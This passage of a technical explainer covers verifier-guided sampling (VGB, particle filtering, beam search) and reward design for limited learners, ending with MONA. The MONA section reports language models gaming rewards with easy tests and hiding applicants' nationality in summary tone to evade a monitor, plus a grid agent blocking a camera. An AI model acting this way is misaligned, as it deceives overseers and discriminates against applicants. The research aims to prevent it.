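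The estimates still contain useful information, because the score after the next digit shows whether the previous digit was good. A sampler that can delete its last digit can use this information, unlike one that only moves forward.

### How VGB backtracks

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), treats generation as a random walk over partial answers:

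1. Start with an empty text.
2. With probability 1/2, stay put for this move. This pause is needed for the mathematical analysis.
3. Otherwise, choose between deleting the last token and adding a new one. Deletion has a weight equal to the estimate for the current text. Each possible new token has a weight equal to its probability under the base model times the estimate for the text including it.
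4. Repeat for a fixed number of moves. If the text is then complete, output it. If not, run the walk again.

For complete answers, VGB uses the true outcome instead of an estimate. In the example with the late signal, not counting pauses, VGB deletes a digit in about 65% of its moves after a 0 and 41% after a 1, so it undoes bad choices more often than good ones.

The walk has the right long-run distribution because the moves between any two neighbouring texts balance. The link between a text and its one-token extension has a weight equal to the base model's probability of the extended text times the estimate for it. Adding the token and deleting it both use this weight, so in the long run the walk visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete answer has only one link, whose weight is its probability under the base model times its true outcome. Complete answers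 therefore appear in exactly the target's proportions in the long run, and errors at earlier steps affect only how quickly the walk approaches those proportions.

The walk generalizes one that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced in 1989 to turn approximate counting into accurate sampling.

### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that the outcome check is exact and that every estimate is within a factor 1 + ε of the true value. To bring the distribution of complete answers within δ of the target, VGB needs on the order of

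H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

moves per run, leaving out other logarithms. A run ends on a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H), so the total grows as H³. Giving complete answers a higher chance of staying put reduces this to H².

The walk takes on the order of H² moves even with a perfect verifier, because the value of a text then equals the average value one token later. Deleting and adding therefore have equal total weight, and the walk has no overall direction. For the three-letter task with 400 letters, H² is 160,000 moves, compared with 400 for ordinary steering. Writing whole answers until one passes would take about 10⁷⁰ attempts.

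A second theorem assumes a limit on average errors instead of on the error in every estimate, and it does not require an exact outcome check. The averages are over answers from the target and cover both overestimates and underestimates. The number of moves grows as H⁵, and the weaker guarantee is only that most of the target's answers are not too rare in VGB's output, so that generating many answers and choosing the best can work.

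Ordinary training may not meet even this condition. It usually minimises squared error on answers from the base model, which may rarely produce text that is likely under the target. Small absolute errors can also be large relative to the true values. On the all-or-nothing chain under coin flips, for example, estimates that are off by a thousandth can be useless for the first ten choices. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that neither a small average error under the base model nor a small absolute error is enough for an efficient method.

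### Brackets, Python tests and a missing letter

In experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped VGB at its first complete answer, which saves time but can bias the output. On the three-letter task with learned values, VGB stayed closer to the target than ordinary steering, and its advantage grew with length.

A harder test used a small language model trained on balanced strings of round and square brackets. Most of the brackets in its training data were square, so it did poorly at completing a string that began with 16 round ones. A verifier learned from 10,000 completions of that string. The table shows results for 3,000 new completions, without a final check.

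| Method | Correct | Different correct answers | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Steering each token by value | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Keeping the best of 8 tokens at each step | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Keeping the best of 32 eight-token blocks | 89.9% | 70 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Always keeping the best-scoring token gave the most correct answers but little variety among them. VGB was almost as accurate and kept the variety. Adding momentum, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, cut the number of steps by four fifths. But in a separate test of how well each method matched the target, the momentum version did no better than ordinary steering.

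That test used 12 difficult beginnings and a final check. VGB's average error was 0.25, against 0.39 for ordinary steering, and it was lower on all 12. VGB averaged about 416 steps per answer. Writing whole answers until one passed took about 604 steps and has no distribution error. VGB therefore saved little computation on such short strings, even before counting the computation used to train the verifier. In the first test, given the base model's success rate, the 10,000 training completions would already have included about 280 correct answers.

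In the next task, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small general language model, wrote test cases for simple Python functions. VGB matched the target's distribution of list lengths better than ordinary steering, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. The two methods did not differ clearly in the types of objects or in the share of distinct test cases (37.4% against 37.0%). VGB was also more accurate than steering, but this advantage disappeared when the verifier's input described only the latest token instead of an average over the whole answer.

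The last task was to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e", which the base model managed in only 6 of 10,000 attempts. The usual method blocks any token containing an "e", which can produce awkward text, including a sentence with the word "hamburgars". This is the same as steering with a verifier that checks only whether the text has broken the rule so far. For VGB, Rohatgi and colleagues combined this check with a constant α, which represents the chance that each remaining token avoids an "e", so they did not need to train a verifier. With α anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent on average than the usual method's, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

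### Many partial answers at once

VGB is slow partly because each move depends on the one before. Particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), instead extends N partial answers in parallel. After each step it copies those whose estimated value has risen and drops those whose value has fallen. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that its distance from the target is at most

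H × √(C_act × (1 + D) / N)

where C_act is action-level coverage and D measures how far the verifier's estimates distort the distribution of partial answers. D depends on average errors, so a few bad estimates matter less than in VGB's main theorem. But the guarantee can require a huge N. For the three-letter task with 400 letters, it takes about 24 million partial answers to guarantee a distance of 0.1, even if D is close to zero.

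Golowich and colleagues also prove a lower bound for particle methods that choose their partial answers without looking at later scores. When estimates are wrong by a constant factor, the number of partial answers any such method needs grows with the length H, at least as fast as log H / log log H.

*On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) analyses particle filtering using Bellman error, the one-step mismatch in value estimates. If each mismatch is at most of order 1/H, where H is the number of steps, the computation required grows polynomially with H instead of exponentially. Over 400 steps, one-step errors of 5% can compound to a factor of about 300 million, but errors of 1/400 compound to only about 2.7. Errors this small therefore keep every estimate within a constant factor of the truth, which VGB's main theorem also requires. Zhu and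 Lu show that steering a single answer without correction cannot get arbitrarily close to the target unless the verifier is perfect.

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends VGB to models that generate continuous data by gradually removing noise. When the experimenters increased the verifier's errors but kept the final score exact, the method reached similar accuracy but took longer, as the theory predicts.

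Whether matching the target matters is less clear on mathematics problems. Golowich and colleagues compared SMC with best-of-N, which writes N separate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 32, SMC did at least as well on the vast majority of 500 problems. But when they varied how sharply the verifier's scores separated good steps from bad ones, a larger distortion often came with higher accuracy. They suspect that sharper scores remove wrong partial answers more effectively but lose some of the target's variety. That trade can be worthwhile for a user who wants one correct answer.

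### Searching for the highest score

Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial answers (the beam width), extends each one, and keeps the extensions with the highest scores. It can fail even when the values are exact, because they describe how the base model would finish an answer, not the best possible finish.

Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example, shown here with answers of 20 random binary digits. If the first digit is 1, the reward is always about 0.002. If the first digit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward after starting with 0 is about 0.001, so a beam search of width up to 512 drops every partial answer that starts with 0 and gets a reward of about 0.002. Sampling answers in proportion to their probability times their reward gives an average reward of at least 1/3.

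Imperfect scores add the same selection problem as in training: the highest score often belongs to an overrated candidate. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, estimate the largest useful number of candidates as

1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

where Δ is the true quality gap between right and wrong candidates and σ is the noise in the scores. The formula gives about 3 candidates when the gap equals the noise, and 91 when the gap is three times as large.

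In a test of three language models on 5,975 reasoning questions, beam search with a width of 4, which compares 16 candidates at each step, raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points when a process reward model scored the candidates. When the score was the language model's own confidence in its text, one model did not improve and the other two lost 3.9 and 5.4 points.

The formula assumes that exactly one candidate is right, however many there are. If each candidate instead has the same chance of being right, and all scores have the same normally distributed noise, a larger pool always makes the top-scoring candidate more likely to be right. The losses therefore suggest that, besides noise, the confidence scores had systematic errors, such as inflated scores for fluent but wrong steps.

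*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) finds that a wider beam reduces the harm from such errors but does not eliminate it. If the search keeps w partial answers, it takes w overrated wrong ones, not just one, to push out a right one. But the search selects again at every step, so the risk builds up over a long answer.

Beam search can still work well when the verifier suits the task. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026), it solved 51.8% of MATH benchmark problems with 64 verifier calls per problem, while best-of-N solved 42.4% with the same number of calls. Beam search was also competitive on MATH in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), probably because the verifier was trained on similar problems. Adding noise to the scores reduced beam search's accuracy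 more than that of the paper's sampling-based method, especially on science questions.

The effect of scoring errors also depends on where the step scores come from. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves an advantage for beam search over best-of-N when the search ranks partial answers by token probabilities estimated from sampled continuations. An outside reward model scores only the complete answers, so its errors cannot affect the earlier steps.

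Best-of-N also avoids errors in step scores, but it is still vulnerable to errors in the final score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that when the outcome reward model is imperfect, the best guarantee any method can give depends on how well the base model covers good answers.

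## Designing rewards for a learner with limited computation

A learner that plans only a few steps ahead, or sees only part of its surroundings, can achieve the designer's goal better when its reward differs from that goal. With unlimited data and computation, a different reward would bring no benefit.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and colleagues introduced this idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, with evolution as the designer. Evolution selects for success across environments, but the rewards an animal experiences can be for other things, such as eating. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) apply the idea to artificial agents in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*.

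Let G(τ) be the designer's score for a trajectory τ, and let C be the set of rewards the designer could give the agent. The optimal reward is

R* = the R in C that maximises E[G(τ)] when the agent acts to maximise R

The agent's other features, such as its planning depth, stay fixed. C includes the designer's own goal, so R* cannot do worse than that goal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that R* does strictly better for many limited agents, but no better for an unlimited one.

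In one of their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in a 3 × 3 grid made up of three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan any number of steps ahead, but it sees the worm only when it is standing on it, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. The best reward that Sorg and colleagues found was

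0.147 × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + 0.989 × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Most of the reward is therefore for doing something it hasn't done recently.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | 2 |
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
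| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

When its reward was the designer's goal, the bird did far worse than an agent moving at random. This is probably because once it has found a worm in one corridor, its model predicts a small chance of food there and none anywhere else. It therefore keeps going back, but the new worm is always in a different corridor. The reward for novelty sends it to the other corridors, even though its model still can't predict where the food is.

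When the bird could see everything but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, changing its reward sometimes helped as much as two extra steps of planning. The benefit disappeared when the bird could plan eight steps ahead, which is enough to reach a worm from anywhere in the grid.

Rewards can also compensate for a bad model. In another grid, the bird couldn't tell two positions in a dark room apart, so the routes it planned through the room didn't work. It ate 0.0138 worms per step when rewarded only for eating. Adding a penalty for going where its predictions had been wrong, and a small bonus for rarely tried actions, raised this to 0.0895, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. The same reward worked well in a grid where the problem was a strong fan instead of a dark room.

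The designer has to find such a reward. Sorg and colleagues did so by running many agents with different rewards, which also takes computation. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead improve the reward gradually while the agent acts.

### Planning for a shorter horizon

A designer can also change the discount factor. Planning with a lower discount factor than the one in the goal saves computation. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that it can also produce a better policy when the learner has estimated its model from data.

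Their explanation is overfitting. For a fixed reward function, they count the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of transitions. With a discount of zero, the count is one if no state has tied rewards, because the learner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The count never falls as the discount rises. In a task with 10 states and two actions, it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, unless every state offers the same highest reward. A learner with a higher discount therefore chooses from more policies, and errors in the model are more likely to make a bad one look good.

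Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the goal uses a discount γ_goal, and the learner plans with a lower discount γ. With n samples of every state and action, the loss at any state is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

(γ_goal − γ) / [(1 − γ_goal)(1 − γ)] + [2/(1 − γ)²] × √(log(2SA|Π|/δ) / (2n))

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies just described. The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and the second comes from errors in the model. With γ_goal = 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90 but cuts the multiplier on the square root from 20,000 to 200. No policy can have a return above 100 in this example, so the bound explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

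Jiang and colleagues measured the best planning discount on 1,000 random tasks with 10 states and a γ_goal of 0.99. The learner had between 5 and 50 recorded attempts of ten steps each. The best discount averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, and it rose as the learner got more data. They also tested a planner that had an accurate simulator but could sample only a limited number of possible futures. Its best planning depth grew with the number of samples too.

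A designer can choose the discount by cross-validation. The learner plans with a model built from part of the data, and the designer evaluates the resulting plan with the goal's discount in a model built from the rest. In the random tasks, this came close to the best fixed discount for every amount of data.

### Why the timing of rewards matters for the discount

Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found that lowering the discount greatly improved play in Tetris, where a learner earns a reward for each line it clears. All lines count equally, no matter when they are cleared, so the natural discount is 1. With that discount, approximate value iteration cleared about 4,000 lines per game. With a discount between 0.84 and 0.88, it cleared just over 20,000.

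Petrik and Scherrer split the loss into a discount error, from optimising a goal with less weight on the future, and an approximation error, from imperfect value estimates. Lowering the discount factor increases the first and reduces the second. Standard bounds predict that this trade is often worthwhile, but they show that the bounds are too loose to explain why a lower discount factor helps. They prefer the explanation that errors enter the value estimates at every step while rewards arrive less often, so lowering the discount factor removes more error than reward. In Tetris, for example, the board is 10 squares wide and each piece covers four, so completing a line for a reward takes 2.5 pieces on average.

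This argument depends on rewards arriving regularly. If the only reward comes after 100 steps, a discount of 0.86 shrinks it to less than a millionth of its size when valued from the start, and even small estimation errors would hide it. On the additive chain from earlier sections, a learner with stepwise rewards could use a discount of zero and still find the best policy, because each right action is rewarded immediately and no action affects later steps. If the total were given at the end, a discount of zero would leave only the last action with any reward. Stepwise rewards therefore let the designer shorten the horizon, so fewer errors build up.

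Even with an accurate model, a short planning horizon can lead to worse plans. Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies properties of tasks that limit this loss, some of which depend only on the reward function.

### Replacing the distant future with a guess

A designer who shortens the horizon can make up for the missing rewards with a guess about the future. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this HuRL. It starts from a function h(s), which guesses the optimal value of each state, and a number λ between 0 and 1. The learner's reward and discount become

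r(s, a) + (1 − λ) × γ × E[h(s′)] and λγ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the learner compares actions only by their immediate reward plus the discounted value estimate for the next state. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, rewards matter for roughly the next 17 steps instead of 100.

A policy's loss in the original task is the sum of two parts. The regret measures how far the policy is from the best one for the new reward, and the bias comes from optimising the new reward instead of the original. If h is within ε of the optimal values everywhere, apart from a constant, the bias is at most

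[(1 − λγ)/(1 − γ)]² × ε

With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 10,000 for λ = 0 and about 35 for λ = 0.95. HuRL raises λ as the learner collects data, so it relies less on the guess.

A guess at the optimal values is useful if it ranks the states correctly. In a small chain task, the values of a random policy were a good guess because they rose and fell along the chain in the same way as the optimal values. The values of a short-sighted policy were a bad guess, although that policy earned more than the random one from the starting state. With λ = 0.5, HuRL found the best policy when given the random policy's values, but not when given the short-sighted policy's values.

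On simulated robot tasks, HuRL usually learned faster than the same algorithm without a guess, although the gain was small on one task, and on another it may have settled on a worse policy. Potential-based shaping with the same guesses did worse than the original reward. This is consistent with the shaping theorem, which guarantees the same best policy but not faster learning. With shaping, the learner kept its long horizon, so it still had to estimate rewards far in the future. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan also suspect that shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which the algorithm is sensitive.

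### How many attempts a good guess can save

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, calculate how much a guess can reduce the data a learner needs while exploring. They assume that the optimal value of every state is at most β times the guess. The learner then uses the guess in two ways:

- It never lets a value estimate exceed β times the guess, so it can quickly rule out actions that lead to unpromising states.
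- It gives smaller exploration bonuses where the guess is low, so it spends fewer attempts there.

For a standard exploring learner, the main term of the regret over K attempts grows as H² × √(SAK). With the guess, it grows as

H × β × (largest guess) × √(S_left × A × K)

where S_left is the number of states that the guess does not rule out. In a maze where the learner starts in the middle and the guess rules out one half, S_left is half of S. The learner then needs about half as many attempts to reach the same average regret.

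The saving in H can look much larger, but most of it comes from knowing the scale of the return, which a designer can often supply without shaping. If the only reward is 1 at the goal and H = 100, replacing H² with H × β × 1 reduces the factor from 10,000 to 150 for β = 1.5. A guess of 1 for every state also satisfies the assumption, with β = 1, even though it contains no information about where the goal is.

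The simulations fit this account. The guess helped most in a maze with a long corridor leading in the wrong direction, and much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. A slightly less accurate guess made little difference, as β = 1.2 and β = 1.5 gave similar results, but very large values of β slowed learning, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal.

### How far ahead a learner really has to look

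Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, offer a way to predict when a reward will be easy to learn from. They calculated exact values for 155 deterministic tasks, mostly video games, and checked whether a learner could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value under a completely random policy.

| Is this choice always optimal? | PPO found the best policy | PPO did not |
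|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 tasks | 24 tasks |
| No | 15 tasks | 36 tasks |

The choice was optimal in about two-thirds of the tasks. PPO, a common training method, solved 77% of those tasks and 29% of the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues study a simple learner that tries every sequence of k actions, completes each one m times with random actions, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions per step, each decision uses Aᵏ × m attempts. This equals A raised to the power k + log_A(m), and that exponent is the effective horizon. The data needed grows exponentially with the effective horizon rather than the full horizon, and the effective horizon was much shorter in most of the 155 tasks.

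On the 20-step additive chain, comparing two actions by their average totals took about 76 attempts, so the effective horizon is about 6. On the all-or-nothing chain, the random policy's Q-values are also higher for the right action, but the learner needs about half a million random attempts starting with that action to see one success. The effective horizon is therefore about 20, the same as the full horizon. If the learner instead completes each attempt with a policy that picks the right action 90% of the time, the effective horizon falls to about 4.

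Laidlaw and colleagues report that the effective horizon predicts how much reward shaping and pretrained policies help. In a task without discounting, though, potential-based shaping doesn't change how actions compare, so the effective horizon stays the same. Such shaping therefore doesn't help a learner that always plays to the end, but it can help a lot when the learner stops early and guesses the value of the rest.

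### When a slightly wrong step reward wins and then loses

In HuRL and in Gupta and colleagues' method, a bad guess need not do permanent harm, because the learner still gets the original reward. Many practical step rewards lack this protection. Gupta and colleagues note that designers rarely use potential-based shaping and usually write rewards by hand, which can change the goal. More data and computation reduce estimation errors, but they don't fix a reward that is designed for the wrong goal.

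A small case shows how the same reward can be the better choice at one budget and the worse choice at another. An attempt has 20 steps, and each step offers 100 actions:

- 50 right actions, which each add 0.05 to the true return;
- 49 wrong actions, which add nothing;
- one trick action, which also adds nothing.

The step reward equals each action's true contribution, except for the trick, which it scores at 0.06. It is therefore incorrect for one action in a hundred.

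Two learners each make n attempts with random actions. One receives the step rewards and builds a policy from the highest-scoring action it has found at each step. The other receives only the true total of each attempt and repeats the best attempt it has made. The table gives average results.

| Attempts | Total step reward of first learner | Its true return | True return of outcome learner |
|---|---|---|---|
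| 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 1.04 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 500 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 0.83 |

After five attempts, the step-reward learner does much better than the outcome learner, which would need more than 5,000 attempts to match that result. But with more attempts, the step-reward learner finds the trick at more and more steps. Its step reward keeps rising while its true return falls, dropping below the outcome learner's after about 30 attempts.

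Making the error smaller wouldn't help. If the trick scored 0.0501 instead of 0.06, the true returns would be the same, because the learner always takes the highest score. The harm depends on how easily the learner can find a mistake in the reward, and a stronger learner finds it sooner. A better method of learning from totals would also move the crossover earlier.

A designer can get much of the benefit of both by starting with step rewards and moving to outcome rewards before the trick becomes common. HuRL's rising λ follows a similar schedule, and so did the fading step score in the video-editing experiment described earlier.

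### Optimising one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address a related problem. A learner may use one step to prepare the exploitation of a later reward, in a way that its overseer doesn't notice. The overseer here is whoever scores the steps, such as a person or another model. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary learner chooses each action to maximise

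reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

A learner trained with MONA maximises

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

Before seeing what an action leads to, the overseer bases approval on how useful they expect it to be later. The learner can still follow long plans, but training reinforces only steps whose value the overseer can foresee.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a learner trained this way, unlike an ordinary learner, has no incentive to influence later states and rewards when it chooses an action. It still has an incentive to influence the current reward and approval, for example by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good.

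MONA also removes the need to estimate values from long attempts, but it replaces estimation errors with the overseer's errors. If reward plus approval is always within δ of the optimal Q-value, the learner can lose up to 2δ at each step, or 2Hδ over an attempt of H steps. For 20 steps and δ = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.4, and more training data will not reduce this bound. MONA does avoid the double counting that makes Q-values unsafe as ordinary step rewards, because the learner never adds approvals together.

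#### What the experiments found

Two of the three experiments trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step could influence the first step.

In the programming task, the model wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for each valid test, but not for covering the problem well. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA led to a lower measured reward but better code.

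In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary model's decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA model's decisions did not change. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

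The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects the block going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second block and earn the reward twice. Agents that optimised over more steps were more likely to learn this exploit. The agent trained with MONA did not learn it, and usually behaved as intended if the approval was accurate. Noisier approval made this agent more likely to fail the task, but a slightly longer horizon could restore good performance without the exploit.

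These tests show that the method can work when a designer has built in a known exploit. They provide less evidence about long tasks, since both experiments with language models had only two steps.

#### What MONA gives up

Approval must not depend on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested what happens when it does. On the loan task, they had a frozen copy of the model finish each attempt and used the result as the approval. The model again learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. They therefore rule out step scores made from sampled completions, such as Math-Shepherd's. A designer has to choose between scores that track real outcomes and scores that don't reward exploits the overseer can't foresee.

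An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that the overseer would not recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Go has a reliable outcome reward, so using MONA there would sacrifice such moves for little benefit. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, and intend it for much more capable ones whose plans people can't evaluate.

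MONA does not prevent exploits that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that returns the expected answer to each test. MONA would not help with the trick action in the table above, because that action earns its inflated score immediately. Smaller steps are easier to check, but they leave more of the planning to the overseer. A compromise is to optimise over the next M steps and use approval for what follows.

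In 2020, Richard Ngo raised a broader objection to short-sighted training: a model may learn to pursue long-term goals even if its training never rewards them. Farquhar and colleagues discuss this objection and accept that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning, so a model could still exploit rewards over several steps for other reasons.

### Checks a designer can run

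Fairly simple measurements can detect several of the problems in this and earlier sections. The most basic one tests whether the goal is additive. The designer can take failed attempts that contain two known mistakes and measure the gain from correcting each mistake alone and from correcting both. If the goal is additive, the gain from correcting both equals the sum of the separate gains. On the additive chain, this gives 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. On the all-or-nothing chain, correcting either mistake alone gains nothing, while correcting both gains 1. In that case, the learner probably needs labels for parts of the attempt, or a starting policy that already succeeds sometimes.

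The success rate shows whether outcome rewards can work at all. If 60 attempts contain no success, the true rate is probably below 5%. At a rate of 5%, about 56% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success, which a method like GRPO needs in order to learn from a group. At 1%, only 15% of groups do. The designer should measure the rate separately for different kinds of problem, because an average can hide problems that the policy never solves.

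If the learner uses a critic, the designer can compare its estimates with rollouts, real continuations from the same point. The test should check how well the critic ranks actions as well as its average error, which takes a lot of sampling. When each action succeeds about half the time, 200 continuations per action leave a standard error of 0.05 in the estimated difference between two actions' success rates. A few dozen starting points may be enough to find a serious problem, as long as some are far from the end, where *From Outcomes to Steps* found critics close to chance.

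The designer can check whether step scores cancel by adding them up over complete attempts from the same starting state, leaving out the outcome reward. For potential-based shaping without discounting, the sum is the same for every attempt. If the sum rises when an attempt contains extra planning, repeated checks or a detour, the learner can earn reward without making progress.

A reward can pass this test and still be exploited. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies an agent that earns reward by reducing its internal needs. Its total reward equals its need at the start minus its need at the end, so it cannot accumulate reward by repeating a cycle. A standard learner still found and used an action that reset the needs directly. So the designer also has to look for actions that change the measurements the reward depends on.

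The most direct check is to score a set of policies by both step reward and outcome, and count how many pairs the two rank in the same order. The result depends heavily on which policies are included. In the example with the trick action, the policies from 1, 5 and 20 attempts form three pairs, and the rankings agree on two of them. Adding the policies from 100 and 500 attempts makes ten pairs, but the rankings still agree on only two. A test on weak policies can therefore make a step reward look much safer than it is, so the comparison should include policies trained with at least as much computation as the final run.
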